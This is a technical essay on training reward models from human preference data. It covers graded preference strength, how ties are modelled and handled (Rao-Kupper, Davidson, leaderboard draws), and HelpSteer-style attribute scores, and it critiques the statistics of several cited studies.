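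Chance could account for many of these differences, because Afsharrad and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed. Their experiment on noisy labels gives a rough idea of how much the results vary. When they shifted 75% of the training grades by one level, the symmetric model's RewardBench average fell from 84.3% to 80.8%, but when they shifted all of the grades, it was 84.6%. More noise shouldn't make a reward model better, so the difference of almost 4 points probably reflects luck in training. That is more than the symmetric model's lead over the best of margins, weights and soft labels in ten of the twelve settings, or its deficit where it lost.

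Afsharrad and colleagues take the same experiment as evidence that learned thresholds absorb systematic errors in grading. But they shifted each grade up or down at random, so the errors weren't systematic. An annotator who always overstates how strong the preference is would need a separate test. Shifting a grade by one level also almost never changes which response won, except in pairs graded equal. So if the model does just as well with every grade off by one, the exact grades can't be adding much to its accuracy.

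The main comparison also leaves out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods gain from the grades. A separate RewardBench test with the Llama model and HelpSteer2 does include it. The plain model made 433 errors and the symmetric ordinal model made 282, but these numbers seem hard to reconcile with the main results. With 2,985 items, 282 errors would put the ordinal model's accuracy at 91%. Its category scores in the main results run from 73% to 94%, and the only category above 90%, ordinary chat, is a small part of the benchmark.

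### Can the model predict the grade?

An ordinal model predicts which grade an annotator will give, as well as which response will win. Afsharrad and colleagues report that on HelpSteer3 validation data, their model gets the exact grade right about 55% of the time and comes within one grade about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, it was exactly right for 29.7% of pairs and within one grade for 72.5%. Its exact accuracy on the HelpSteer2 training pairs was 60.2%, so much of what it learned about grades didn't carry over to new pairs.

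About 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs have an average grade of 0, and another 33% are "slightly better" in one direction or the other. A baseline that always predicts "equal" would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time. The ordinal model clearly beats this baseline, though not by much on exact grades.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether thresholds could be added after training. They froze models trained with margins, weights or soft labels and fitted thresholds to their reward gaps. The best model got 16.1% of the grades exactly right and 48.7% within one grade. They conclude that the rewards and thresholds have to be learned together. But all three models did worse than the constant guess, which suggests that something went wrong in the fitting and makes them a weak baseline.

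### Smaller errors or smaller rewards?

*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that the symmetric ordinal model's mistakes were 87% smaller than the plain model's. When the plain model ranked a RewardBench pair the wrong way round, it scored the worse response 3.83 points higher on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. The ordinal model's largest mistake was about 2.5 points, compared with 20 for the plain model. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that a model that errs only narrowly should be safer, because confident mistakes could badly misdirect the assistant during reinforcement learning.

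This comparison depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between the two models. Dividing all of the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would also cut its average error by 87%, without changing any rankings.

The ordinal model should produce smaller rewards because its training penalizes large thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair already falls between the right thresholds, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss, so both would grow forever without a limit. They therefore add a penalty, $\lambda \sum \zeta^2$, that keeps the thresholds small. This also limits the rewards, which have to stay in proportion to the thresholds. In the paper's plots, the average reward on new data settles between 0 and 2 for chosen responses and between −1 and −2 for rejected ones. The plain loss has no such limit, so training keeps widening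 the reward gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

The two models' reported errors seem to differ mainly in scale. The plain model's largest mistake is 5.2 times its average mistake, and the ordinal model's is 5.0 times. If the ordinal method had specifically removed the most confident mistakes, this ratio should have fallen much further.

A fairer test would divide the size of each model's errors by its typical gap on the pairs it ranks correctly, but the paper doesn't report those gaps. The scale of the rewards does have some effect in practice, because developers weigh the reward against a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the original assistant. Making rewards 7.6 times smaller has the same effect as making $\beta$ 7.6 times larger. But developers tune $\beta$ anyway, and smaller rewards also shrink the useful differences between good and bad responses. The drop from 433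 errors to 282 is a better argument for the method because it doesn't depend on the scale.

The penalty also weakens one advantage of learned thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues criticize margins and weights because developers have to set them by hand for each dataset, but their own method needs a value for $\lambda$, and the best value varied between models and datasets. With a weak penalty, the thresholds also jumped suddenly during training, and the researchers had to avoid versions of the model saved during those periods.

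### Predicting a range of scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that replaces the single reward with a probability for each score from 1 to 9. It reads these from the probabilities that the language model gives to the digits as its next token. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

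$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} P(s_A = i)\, P(s_B < i)$$

If a reward model gives response A a 70% chance of scoring 6 and a 30% chance of scoring 4, while response B is equally likely to score 4 or 5, A beats B with a probability of 0.7. The spread of predicted scores can also show the model's uncertainty about a response, which a single reward can't. A response that some people love and others hate, such as one full of puns, can have a peak at each end of the scale.

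Training requires only choices between responses, without grades of preference strength. An optional extra step uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each response, and trains the model to score these responses within 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3, respectively. The labels give some of the same information as a preference grade, since the difference between a good response and a bad one is usually large. They also show whether both responses are bad, which a preference grade cannot show.

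One experiment includes the plain Bradley-Terry loss with and without a margin. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,000 role-playing examples, either alone or mixed with the same amount of general data, and measured how often it ranked pairs correctly:

| Method | Role-play data only | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 71.0% | 75.3% |
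| Range of scores, choices only | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Range of scores, with quality labels | 72.1% | 75.8% |

The margin added 0.6 and 1.5 points. On the mixed data, Bradley-Terry with a margin ranked pairs better than the new method did without quality labels. The last row has the best results, but it also uses extra labels, so those results don't show that predicting a range of scores makes better use of the same information. On general benchmarks, where an AI supplied most of the quality labels, the extra step had mixed effects. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiable answers but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench.

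### Using grades without a reward model

Developers can use the same losses in DPO, which replaces the reward with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, a measure of how much likelier the assistant has become to write a response. In this setting, a margin usually goes by the name of *offset*:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{rejected}})} - m_k\right)$$

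Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter assistant on HelpSteer2-Preference with the plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO. They tested the results on three benchmarks in which GPT-4-Turbo judges the assistant's responses:

| Version of DPO | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Scaled | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

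They say that the scaled version performs best and that this shows the importance of modeling preference strength. The results hardly support this, because the three versions are indistinguishable on both AlpacaEval (standard error of about 1.7 points) and Arena-Hard (95% interval of nearly 3 points either way).

The margins may have done so little because Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.001 for the margin version. At that value, a gap of 3 would require the chosen response to become $e^{3000}$ times likelier relative to the rejected one. Training can't achieve that, so the gap stays close to 0 throughout. The margin loss then weights the three grades by about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, which gives "much better" only 30% more influence than "slightly better". Margins that suit a reward model can therefore be far too large for DPO, and a developer who uses offsets should choose them together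 with $\beta$. Scaling doesn't have this problem, because its weights keep the same ratio at any gap.

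## Should annotators be allowed to call a tie?

When two responses give the same boiling time in nearly the same words, an annotator has no good reason to prefer either. Some interfaces let her call a tie, and others make her pick a winner. Allowing ties affects how carefully people read, how many guesses end up in the data, and how large the gaps between learned rewards are.

### What a tie can mean

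An annotator might not want to pick a winner because both answers about cooking eggs are correct and clear, or because both wrongly recommend twenty minutes for a soft yolk. She might also see small advantages in each answer and be unable to decide which matter more. Or she might not know the correct answer herself, for example if the question is about altitude.

If the responses are equally good or equally bad, the reward gap is near zero. If they are too close to tell apart, the gap is probably small. But if the annotator can't judge them, the gap could be any size, and training the reward model toward a gap of zero would be a mistake.

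Few interfaces distinguish ties between indistinguishable responses from ties between equally poor ones. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, told annotators to use the tie option "very, very rarely", when two responses were indistinguishable or equally poor. HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option, only "Neither response is valid" for serious failures. Its guidelines give the example of two answers that both get the time in Singapore wrong by several hours.

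| Annotator's view | Likely reward gap | Christiano and colleagues | HelpSteer2-Preference | CH-Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | near 0 | tie | must choose | tie |
| Equally bad | near 0 | tie | "Neither response is valid" if very bad, otherwise must choose | tie |
| Too close to tell | small | tie | must choose | choose if at all possible |
| Unable to judge | unknown | "unable to compare" | skip the task | no separate option |

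Merging "equally good" with "equally bad" does not harm a Bradley-Terry reward model, which learns only from differences between responses. But a developer who also wants to remove bad responses from a dataset needs the two labels kept separate. Merging either label with "unable to judge" is worse, because it treats an annotator's inability to judge as evidence that two responses are equal.

### The case for forcing a choice

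Wang and colleagues left out the tie option in HelpSteer2-Preference to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look more closely at small differences. Survey researchers likewise worry that "don't know" and middle options encourage *satisficing*, in which a respondent settles for an easy answer instead of working out what she thinks.

Krosnick and colleagues tested "no opinion" options in nine survey experiments, published in 2002. The option attracted mostly people with less education and people who put little effort into the survey, and people chose it more often on later questions. Leaving it out didn't make people's answers less consistent over time. An annotator on her two hundredth pair of the day is much like a respondent near the end of a long survey, so this evidence favours forced choice.

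Other survey experiments show that people who have to answer will often make something up. In a 1980 study, Bishop and colleagues asked people about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. An annotator who knows nothing about altitude can likewise make up a judgment on a question about boiling eggs in the mountains.

In experiments published in 1981, Schuman and Presser found that a middle option often drew 10 to 20% of respondents or more, but usually changed the balance between the two sides very little. If annotators behave the same way, a tie option would reduce the number of usable choices without changing which response tends to win. But a tie button may tempt annotators more than a middle option tempts survey respondents, because it saves them more work. Respondents usually bring some opinion to a survey, whereas annotators have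 to read two responses to form one.

### Where the ties go

HelpSteer2-Preference forced annotators to choose a side, but 22% of its pairs still ended in a tie, with ratings that averaged to zero. Wang and colleagues could identify these ties only because several people graded each pair. With one label per pair, each tie would have looked like an ordinary preference.

Some guesses probably got through anyway, because the team kept only the three closest grades for each pair. If four annotators see no difference and choose at random between the two "slightly better" grades, at least three will match 62.5% of the time, and the kept grades will then look like a unanimous preference.

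To prevent guessing, the guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter response when the two were otherwise equal. This makes labels more consistent, but a reward model trained on them can learn to prefer short responses when the annotators had no preference. Some annotators resisted the format by writing in their justifications that the two responses were equal.

A forced choice also hides whether annotators are indifferent or disagree. If half the annotators love puns and half hate them, a response full of puns will win half its comparisons with a plain one. Two nearly identical responses will also split the votes evenly. With a tie option, annotators would mostly call the nearly identical pair a tie but would still split over the puns.

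### Two models of a tie

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, so statisticians extended it. Rao and Kupper did so in 1967 by assuming that people can't detect very small differences. An annotator perceives the reward gap $d = r_A - r_B$ with some random noise. She picks A if the perceived gap is above a threshold $\alpha$, picks B if it is below $-\alpha$, and otherwise calls a tie. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, as in the Bradley-Terry model, this gives

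$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

and the chance of a tie is whatever remains. Response A wins as often as it would under plain Bradley-Terry if B had $\alpha$ more reward. This is the ordinal model of preference strength with only one threshold on each side.

Davidson objected in 1970 that this breaks a rule known as Luce's choice axiom, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. The axiom requires the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal $e^{r_A}/e^{r_B}$, which is $e^d$. Davidson kept that ratio and added the condition that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. The three outcomes then have these relative weights:

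$$A \text{ wins}: e^{r_A} \qquad B \text{ wins}: e^{r_B} \qquad \text{tie}: \delta\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}$$

Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives its probability. For two equally good responses, the chance of a tie is $\delta/(2+\delta)$.

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\delta$ to 0.649 makes both models predict 24.5% ties between equal responses. They then diverge as the gap grows:

| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
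|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38%, 24%, 38% | 38%, 24%, 38% |
| 1 | 62%, 20%, 18% | 57%, 22%, 21% |
| 3 | 92%, 5%, 3% | 84%, 12%, 4% |

The models also differ in how the annotator arrives at a tie. With a Rao-Kupper threshold, the annotator always forms an impression of which response is better, and calls a tie when that impression is weak. Davidson's formula is equivalent to two steps. The annotator first decides whether to choose at all, with odds of $(e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2})/\delta$ in favour of choosing. If she chooses, she follows the plain Bradley-Terry model.

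This difference is testable. At a reward gap of 1, an annotator who never calls ties picks A 73% of the time. If she follows the threshold model with $\alpha = 0.5$, she picks A in 77% of the cases where she chooses, because she has filtered out her weakest impressions. If she raises her threshold until equal responses tie half the time, she picks A in 81% of those cases. Under Davidson's model, the share stays at 73% however many ties she calls. Comparing annotators who call many ties with those who call few would help show which model fits better, if they judge the same pairs and are equally skilled.

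The two-step view is also easy to extend. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, use a similar structure to analyse how a language model judge compares items such as cover letters. Their model first predicts whether the judge will mention a feature, such as years of experience, and then which letter the judge will favour on that feature. Each feature has its own baseline chance of being mentioned. A model of human ties could give each annotator or type of prompt its own tendency toward ties.

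### Should developers drop ties, split them or model them?

Developers can drop ties, as InstructGPT did, or train the reward model to predict a 50% chance of each answer being preferred, as WebGPT did. They can also replace the Bradley-Terry loss with one of the tie models, which gives ties their own probability.

Suppose the true reward gap is 1, equal responses tie 24.5% of the time, and the developer has unlimited labels. The table shows the gap that a reward model would learn with each treatment:

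| Treatment of ties | If annotators follow Rao-Kupper | If annotators follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Train toward 50% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Use the matching tie model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If annotators call a tie whenever the difference they perceive falls below a threshold, dropping ties exaggerates the estimated reward gap between responses, because the remaining choices are the more confident ones. Under Davidson's model, dropping ties doesn't bias the gap but wastes labels. Training the reward model to predict a 50% preference on ties shrinks the gap in both cases. Each treatment still gives the better response the higher reward, so how ties are handled affects the size of the rewards more than the reward model's accuracy.

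Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, study what happens when annotators can't enter a tie. They assume annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and flip a coin whenever they would have called a tie. With enough data, this has the same effect as training toward 50%, so the gap of 1 again shrinks to 0.94. For these settings, the error is at most 0.12 at any gap. If equal responses tied half the time, a gap of 1 would shrink to 0.77. The paper proposes adjusting the loss to undo the shrinkage.

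The correction assumes that annotators who can't call a tie flip a coin, though. An annotator might follow her faint impression instead. At a gap of 1, that impression would favour A in 56% of the cases she would have called ties, and her choices overall would follow the plain Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the correction would make the estimated gap too large. A developer would need to know how people guess before using the correction.

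Liu and colleagues argue that ties are common, citing pairs in Anthropic's data that ten reward models scored almost equally on average. In one, a user wants help buying a suit. One response asks about his price range, and the other offers to take him through the process and asks for his measurements. People might well call this a tie, but they might also disagree about which response is better, and the average reward gap can't distinguish between these possibilities.

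### Experiments with tied training data

Chen and colleagues trained translation and summarization models with versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. They treated the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. For summarization, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie.

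Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, made the results worse. The two tie models could use the same pairs without this loss. Their translations and summaries were about as good as those from ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and both models stayed closer to the model they started from.

The team also tested whether the trained translation models could tell clear pairs from tied ones. The table gives results for new sentences, half of them clear pairs and half tied, with the Rao-Kupper formula deciding which pairs count as ties:

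| Training | All pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, ties entered as wins | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |

This test is somewhat unfair to ordinary DPO. With the chosen threshold, a pair counts as a tie only if its reward gap is below about 0.85, and ordinary DPO generally produces much larger gaps. The tie model still does better when the comparison ignores scale. For ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, the spread of the gaps on tied pairs was 1.6 times the average gap on clear pairs, compared with 0.45 times for Rao-Kupper. Ordinary DPO often gave very different rewards to two translations of nearly equal quality.

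The experiment leaves out WebGPT's method of training toward 50% on ties. Ordinary DPO did badly when the researchers entered ties as wins. The results show that developers shouldn't record ties as wins, but they don't show that a special tie model is better than training toward 50%.

None of these ties came from people, either. Liu and colleagues had language models label the ties in their main test, where the tie model beat plain Bradley-Terry. They call the lack of human-labeled ties their main limitation. *TODO* (2024), which trains on "ternary" preferences of win, loss and tie, reports gains over DPO but uses data scored by GPT-4. A tie between two automatic scores means only that the scores are close, so it can't show what an annotator does when she is tired, lacks knowledge or wants to finish quickly.

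In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), annotators compared generated videos on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt, and could call a tie on each. The researchers trained a reward model with the Rao-Kupper formula and report that it separated tied pairs from pairs with a clear winner better than plain Bradley-Terry did. This evidence is closer to what language model developers need, though a tie button saves less effort with two short clips than with two long responses.

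### Ties among more than two responses

Annotators who rank several responses can also tie some of them. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends Davidson's model to choices among any number of items. With three responses, the model allows seven outcomes, because any one can win, any two can share first place, or all three can tie. The weight of a shared win is the geometric mean of the tied responses' values of $e^r$, multiplied by a constant that depends on how many responses tied.

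If the three egg answers have rewards of 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B, and both constants are 0.649, then A wins alone 40% of the time, A and C share first place 16% of the time, and all three tie 9% of the time. Repeating the same choice among the remaining responses can model a full ranking, as in the Plackett-Luce model.

The model also partly supports counting a tie as half a win. If every response is compared with every other equally often, ranking them by wins plus half their ties gives the same order as the fitted model, whatever the tie rate. A developer who wants only an overall ranking from such a balanced set of comparisons can therefore skip the tie model, although counting ties as half wins still understates the gaps between responses.

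### What do draws on a leaderboard measure?

People call ties much more often on public leaderboards than in the training experiments. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 160,000 Arena votes on text chat, web search and questions about images, and 30–40% of the votes in each set were ties. Rating systems usually treat a tie as a sign that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together.

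The researchers went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, but still counted draws when measuring accuracy. Skipping these updates raised accuracy for all four rating systems, by a relative 3.0% on average for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, and 0.7% and 0.5% for the other two. On the search data, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Discarding the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

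Tang and colleagues then looked at when draws happen. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 user questions from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions, and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect, except that draws were slightly rarer in the 10% of votes where the gap was largest.

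These results fit the earlier arithmetic. If 35% of votes are draws regardless of the gap between two models, and the rest follow Bradley-Terry, counting each draw as half a win shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.62. In that case, dropping draws leaves the gap at 1.

However, Arena has also had a "both are bad" button, and the study doesn't separate those votes from other draws. Visitors probably use that button more on hard questions, so merging the two could hide a relationship between difficulty and each kind of draw. The difficulty ratings also came from a language model, and they may differ from the ratings that the people who asked the questions would give.

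The advice to ignore draws doesn't carry over directly to reward models. A leaderboard gives each model one rating for all questions, whereas a reward model scores each response to a particular prompt. If a strong model and a weak one both say correctly that Paris is the capital of France, the draw is poor evidence that the models are equally capable but good evidence that the two responses deserve the same reward. Dropping such a pair could let the reward model score one response higher for its length or layout.

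The study gives a reason to doubt a tie model with a single threshold for every prompt. Two responses to an easy factual question can tie because both are right, while two responses to a difficult legal question can tie because the annotator can't tell which is right. If the interface records both as "tie", the Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses push both reward gaps toward zero. That is right for the factual question, but for the legal one it trains the reward model to score a sound answer and a mistaken one equally. A separate "can't judge" button would let the developer leave out the legal pair and keep the factual one.

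## Do attribute scores, highlights and written reasons add to an overall judgment?

An overall judgment doesn't record the reason for it. If an annotator prefers A's one line about boiling an egg to B's three paragraphs, the developer can't tell whether she noticed B's false claim about salt or just likes short answers. A reward model trained on her choice could learn to favor either accuracy or brevity. Developers can ask for the reason in several ways, from having annotators score separate qualities to having them correct the response, but most take more of the annotator's time.

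### Five scores for each response

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had roughly 200 annotators score 37,120 responses on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. One annotator scored each response on its own. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected scores from at least three people for each of 21,362 responses, and annotators scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other. The table shows each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in both datasets, and its weighted kappa in *HelpSteer2* at the start of the project and in the released data.

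| Attribute | What the annotator scores | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Kappa at the start | Kappa in the released data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | how useful the response is overall | – | – | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | whether it is free of mistakes and covers everything the prompt requires | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | whether it is consistent, easy to follow and free of repetition | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
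| Complexity | from words a child would understand to the language of an expert | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | from direct to wordy | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Kappa rose partly because the team clarified the guidelines and partly because it discarded about half of all annotations, including those from annotators who often disagreed with others. Kappa is low for coherence, but nearly every response was coherent, with an average score of 3.64, and such a narrow spread lowers kappa. Annotators' scores were closer together for coherence than for helpfulness, since one minus kappa, multiplied by the variance, is 0.24 for coherence and 0.34 for helpfulness. Coherence scores still give a reward model little to learn from because they are nearly always high.

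Rating responses on five attributes doesn't guarantee useful labels. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on HelpSteer and on HelpSteer2, which both use five attributes, and it scored 66.1% on RewardBench with the first and 88.8% with the second. The prompts, the responses and the number of annotators per response all differed between the two datasets, so it's unclear which difference mattered most.

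### Halo or real dependence?

Correctness and helpfulness are nearly the same score. In HelpSteer, correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness, and adding the other three attributes raises this only to 73.0%. In HelpSteer2, the difference between a response's helpfulness and correctness scores has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.94 because stronger models nearly always write coherently, so a response's helpfulness depends mainly on its factual accuracy. They may be right, but averaging three people's scores also removes noise, and the HelpSteer2 scores are more spread out. Both would raise the correlation even if annotators judged the same way as before.

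Some of the link must be real, since an answer with the wrong boiling time isn't helpful. The two attributes also overlap by definition, because the guidelines count a missing part of the answer as a fault in correctness. But the correlation could also come from the *halo effect*, in which a general impression affects ratings of separate qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated more strongly than he thought the qualities themselves could.

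Nisbett and Wilson produced a halo effect in a 1977 experiment. Students watched an interview with a lecturer who acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. His appearance and accent were the same in both, but students who saw the warm version mostly found them appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating.

A similar design would work for responses. A researcher could add one false claim to a response, change nothing else, and show the two versions to different annotators. The correctness score should fall, and the helpfulness score might reasonably fall too. But if the claim doesn't contradict anything else in the response, a lower coherence score would be a halo effect.

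An easier check is to compare one annotator's correctness scores with a different annotator's helpfulness scores. If a single annotator's scores have a reliability of about 0.47, like the early HelpSteer2 kappas, then even two identical qualities would correlate at only about 0.47 across annotators. A correlation near that limit would suggest that correctness and helpfulness are related, and one far below it would suggest that each annotator's own impression of a response influenced both of her scores. This check would miss a halo effect shared by all annotators, such as one caused by a confident tone.

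Tone appears to affect judgments of fact. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness and complexity of responses and found that assertiveness distorted annotators' reports of errors. Annotators also preferred more assertive responses, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. Asking for a separate correctness score therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check of the facts. Rewriting a response to sound more assertive can also change its claims, so someone needs to independently verify the claims in a test like this.

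### Turning several scores into one reward

The usual reward model for attribute scores is a regression model with five outputs, one for each attribute. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, though, so the developer has to combine the five. Wang and colleagues used a weighted sum:

$$\text{reward} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

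An answer that scores 3, 4 and 4 on these attributes gets a reward of 6.95, while one that scores 3, 2 and 3 gets 4.90. Complexity and verbosity have zero weight. The team chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench prompts, but other weights might have done nearly as well. Because helpfulness and correctness rise and fall together, moving weight from one to the other changes few rankings.

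Fixed weights apply equally to every prompt, although correctness matters more in a question about drug doses than in a request for a limerick. ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang, Xiong and colleagues released in 2024, uses a small extra network to set the weights for each prompt. This network learns from pairwise preferences after the model has learned to score the attributes. ArmoRM scored 90.8% on RewardBench with only 8 billion parameters, but it also trained on GPT-4's labels and different data, so the score doesn't show how much the learned weights contributed.

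A weighted sum also lets a good score on one attribute make up for a disastrous score on another. To prevent this in the search assistant of the Chinese app RedNote, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, multiply a weighted average of the softer qualities, such as conciseness, by a factor for basic requirements such as factual accuracy and format:

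$$B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1 + \delta}\right)^{1/m}$$

Each $s_i$ is a score from 0 to 1 for one of the $m$ requirements, and $\delta$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. With $\delta$ at 0.01, a response that fully meets two requirements and completely fails a third keeps only 21% of its reward for the softer qualities. An ordinary average of 1, 1 and 0 would leave 67%. The scores come from fixed rules and language model judges, which experts calibrate by giving both detailed scores and overall rankings. In live tests, users searched again 2.81% less often than with the previous system, but the two systems also differed in ways other than how they combined scores.

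The best direct test found no benefit from the additional attributes. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained one regression model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the five-attribute model 92.4%, a gap that could be chance. The five-attribute model scored no higher despite an unfair advantage, because the team had chosen its five weights on RewardBench itself, trying every combination from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million. It did better only on the harder chat items, at 85.5% against 84.2%.

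### What separate scores are good for

Attribute scores let developers control an assistant. HelpSteer was meant for SteerLM, a method that trains the assistant on responses labeled with their scores so that a user can request any combination of scores. When Wang and colleagues raised the requested verbosity, the average response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. Complexity was harder to control, since raising the requested level moved the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

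They also removed each attribute from training in turn, which lowered the assistant's MT-Bench score from 7.54 to between 6.92 and 7.17, and concluded that all five attributes contribute. However, they had requested a score of 4 for every attribute, including verbosity, and GPT-4, which graded the responses, tends to favour long ones. Without any of the HelpSteer attributes, the responses were 31% shorter and scored 6.90, so some of the gain may come from length.

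Wang and colleagues argue that a separate verbosity score also helps a reward model distinguish length from quality. But if annotators give padded answers higher helpfulness scores, the model's helpfulness output will still learn to reward padding. The developer can then correct for this by giving verbosity a negative weight, which isn't possible with an overall score alone. In HelpSteer2 there was little to correct, since verbosity and helpfulness barely correlate.

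Attribute scores also help identify what is wrong with a model. A developer can't tell from an overall score of 2 whether to work on facts or on style. The HelpSteer team chose its attributes after noticing that an assistant trained on OpenAssistant's data sometimes got facts wrong, oversimplified or rambled.

Developers can also use the scores to represent users with different tastes. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 scores to define a range of preference targets and tests whether a model can adapt to each. But steering a model doesn't always require human scores. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a method for making responses more helpful, coherent and concise. The method uses questions from HelpSteer but not its ratings.

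### Do the extra questions change the choice?

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference always scored the attributes before choosing the response they preferred, so the scores could have influenced the choice. An annotator who has just rated correctness is likely to have it in mind when choosing.

Survey answers can depend heavily on whether a general question comes before or after a specific one. In a 1991 study by Schwarz, Strack and Mai, people's satisfaction with life correlated at 0.32 with their satisfaction with their relationship when they answered the general question first, and at 0.67 when they answered the relationship question first. If annotators behave the same way, asking for attributes first would tie the overall choice more closely to the attributes on the developer's list, and qualities missing from the list would count for less.

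Giving reasons can change a judgment too. In an experiment published in 1991, Wilson and Schooler asked students to rate strawberry jams. The students' ratings correlated with experts' ratings at 0.55 when they gave no reasons, and at 0.11 when they first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. This result may not apply to judging responses, because looking for reasons might lead an annotator to check a claim she would otherwise have believed.

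No published study seems to have tested either effect on judgments of language model responses. In a simple test, half of the annotators would choose first and score afterwards, the other half would do the reverse, and both groups would judge the same pairs.

### Written reasons

HelpSteer2-Preference annotators explained each choice in their own words after making it. The average explanation was four sentences, or about 100 words, which most people would need two or three minutes to type. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify what the explanations mentioned. Helpfulness appeared in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%. Only 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness or persuasiveness.

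The team takes this as a sign that its guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But the annotators had just scored the same five attributes, so they were likely to write about them anyway. The explanations also can't show whether style affected the choice, because an annotator swayed by a confident tone may sincerely write that the response was more accurate.

The researchers then trained a model to read both responses, write an explanation and name the winner. They compared it with versions that left out some of the text:

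| What the model learned to write | All of RewardBench | Harder chat | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation and winner | 88.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% |
| One sentence naming the winner, sometimes with a reason | 88.4% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| Only "1" or "2" | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.9% |

Training on the choice alone gave the best overall result. The full explanations helped on the harder chat items, which most resemble the training data. Their lower overall result came mostly from mathematics and code, and the team had filtered code out of its prompts because the annotators weren't programmers. Explanations of preferences on topics such as travel plans may not help much with tasks such as checking a proof.

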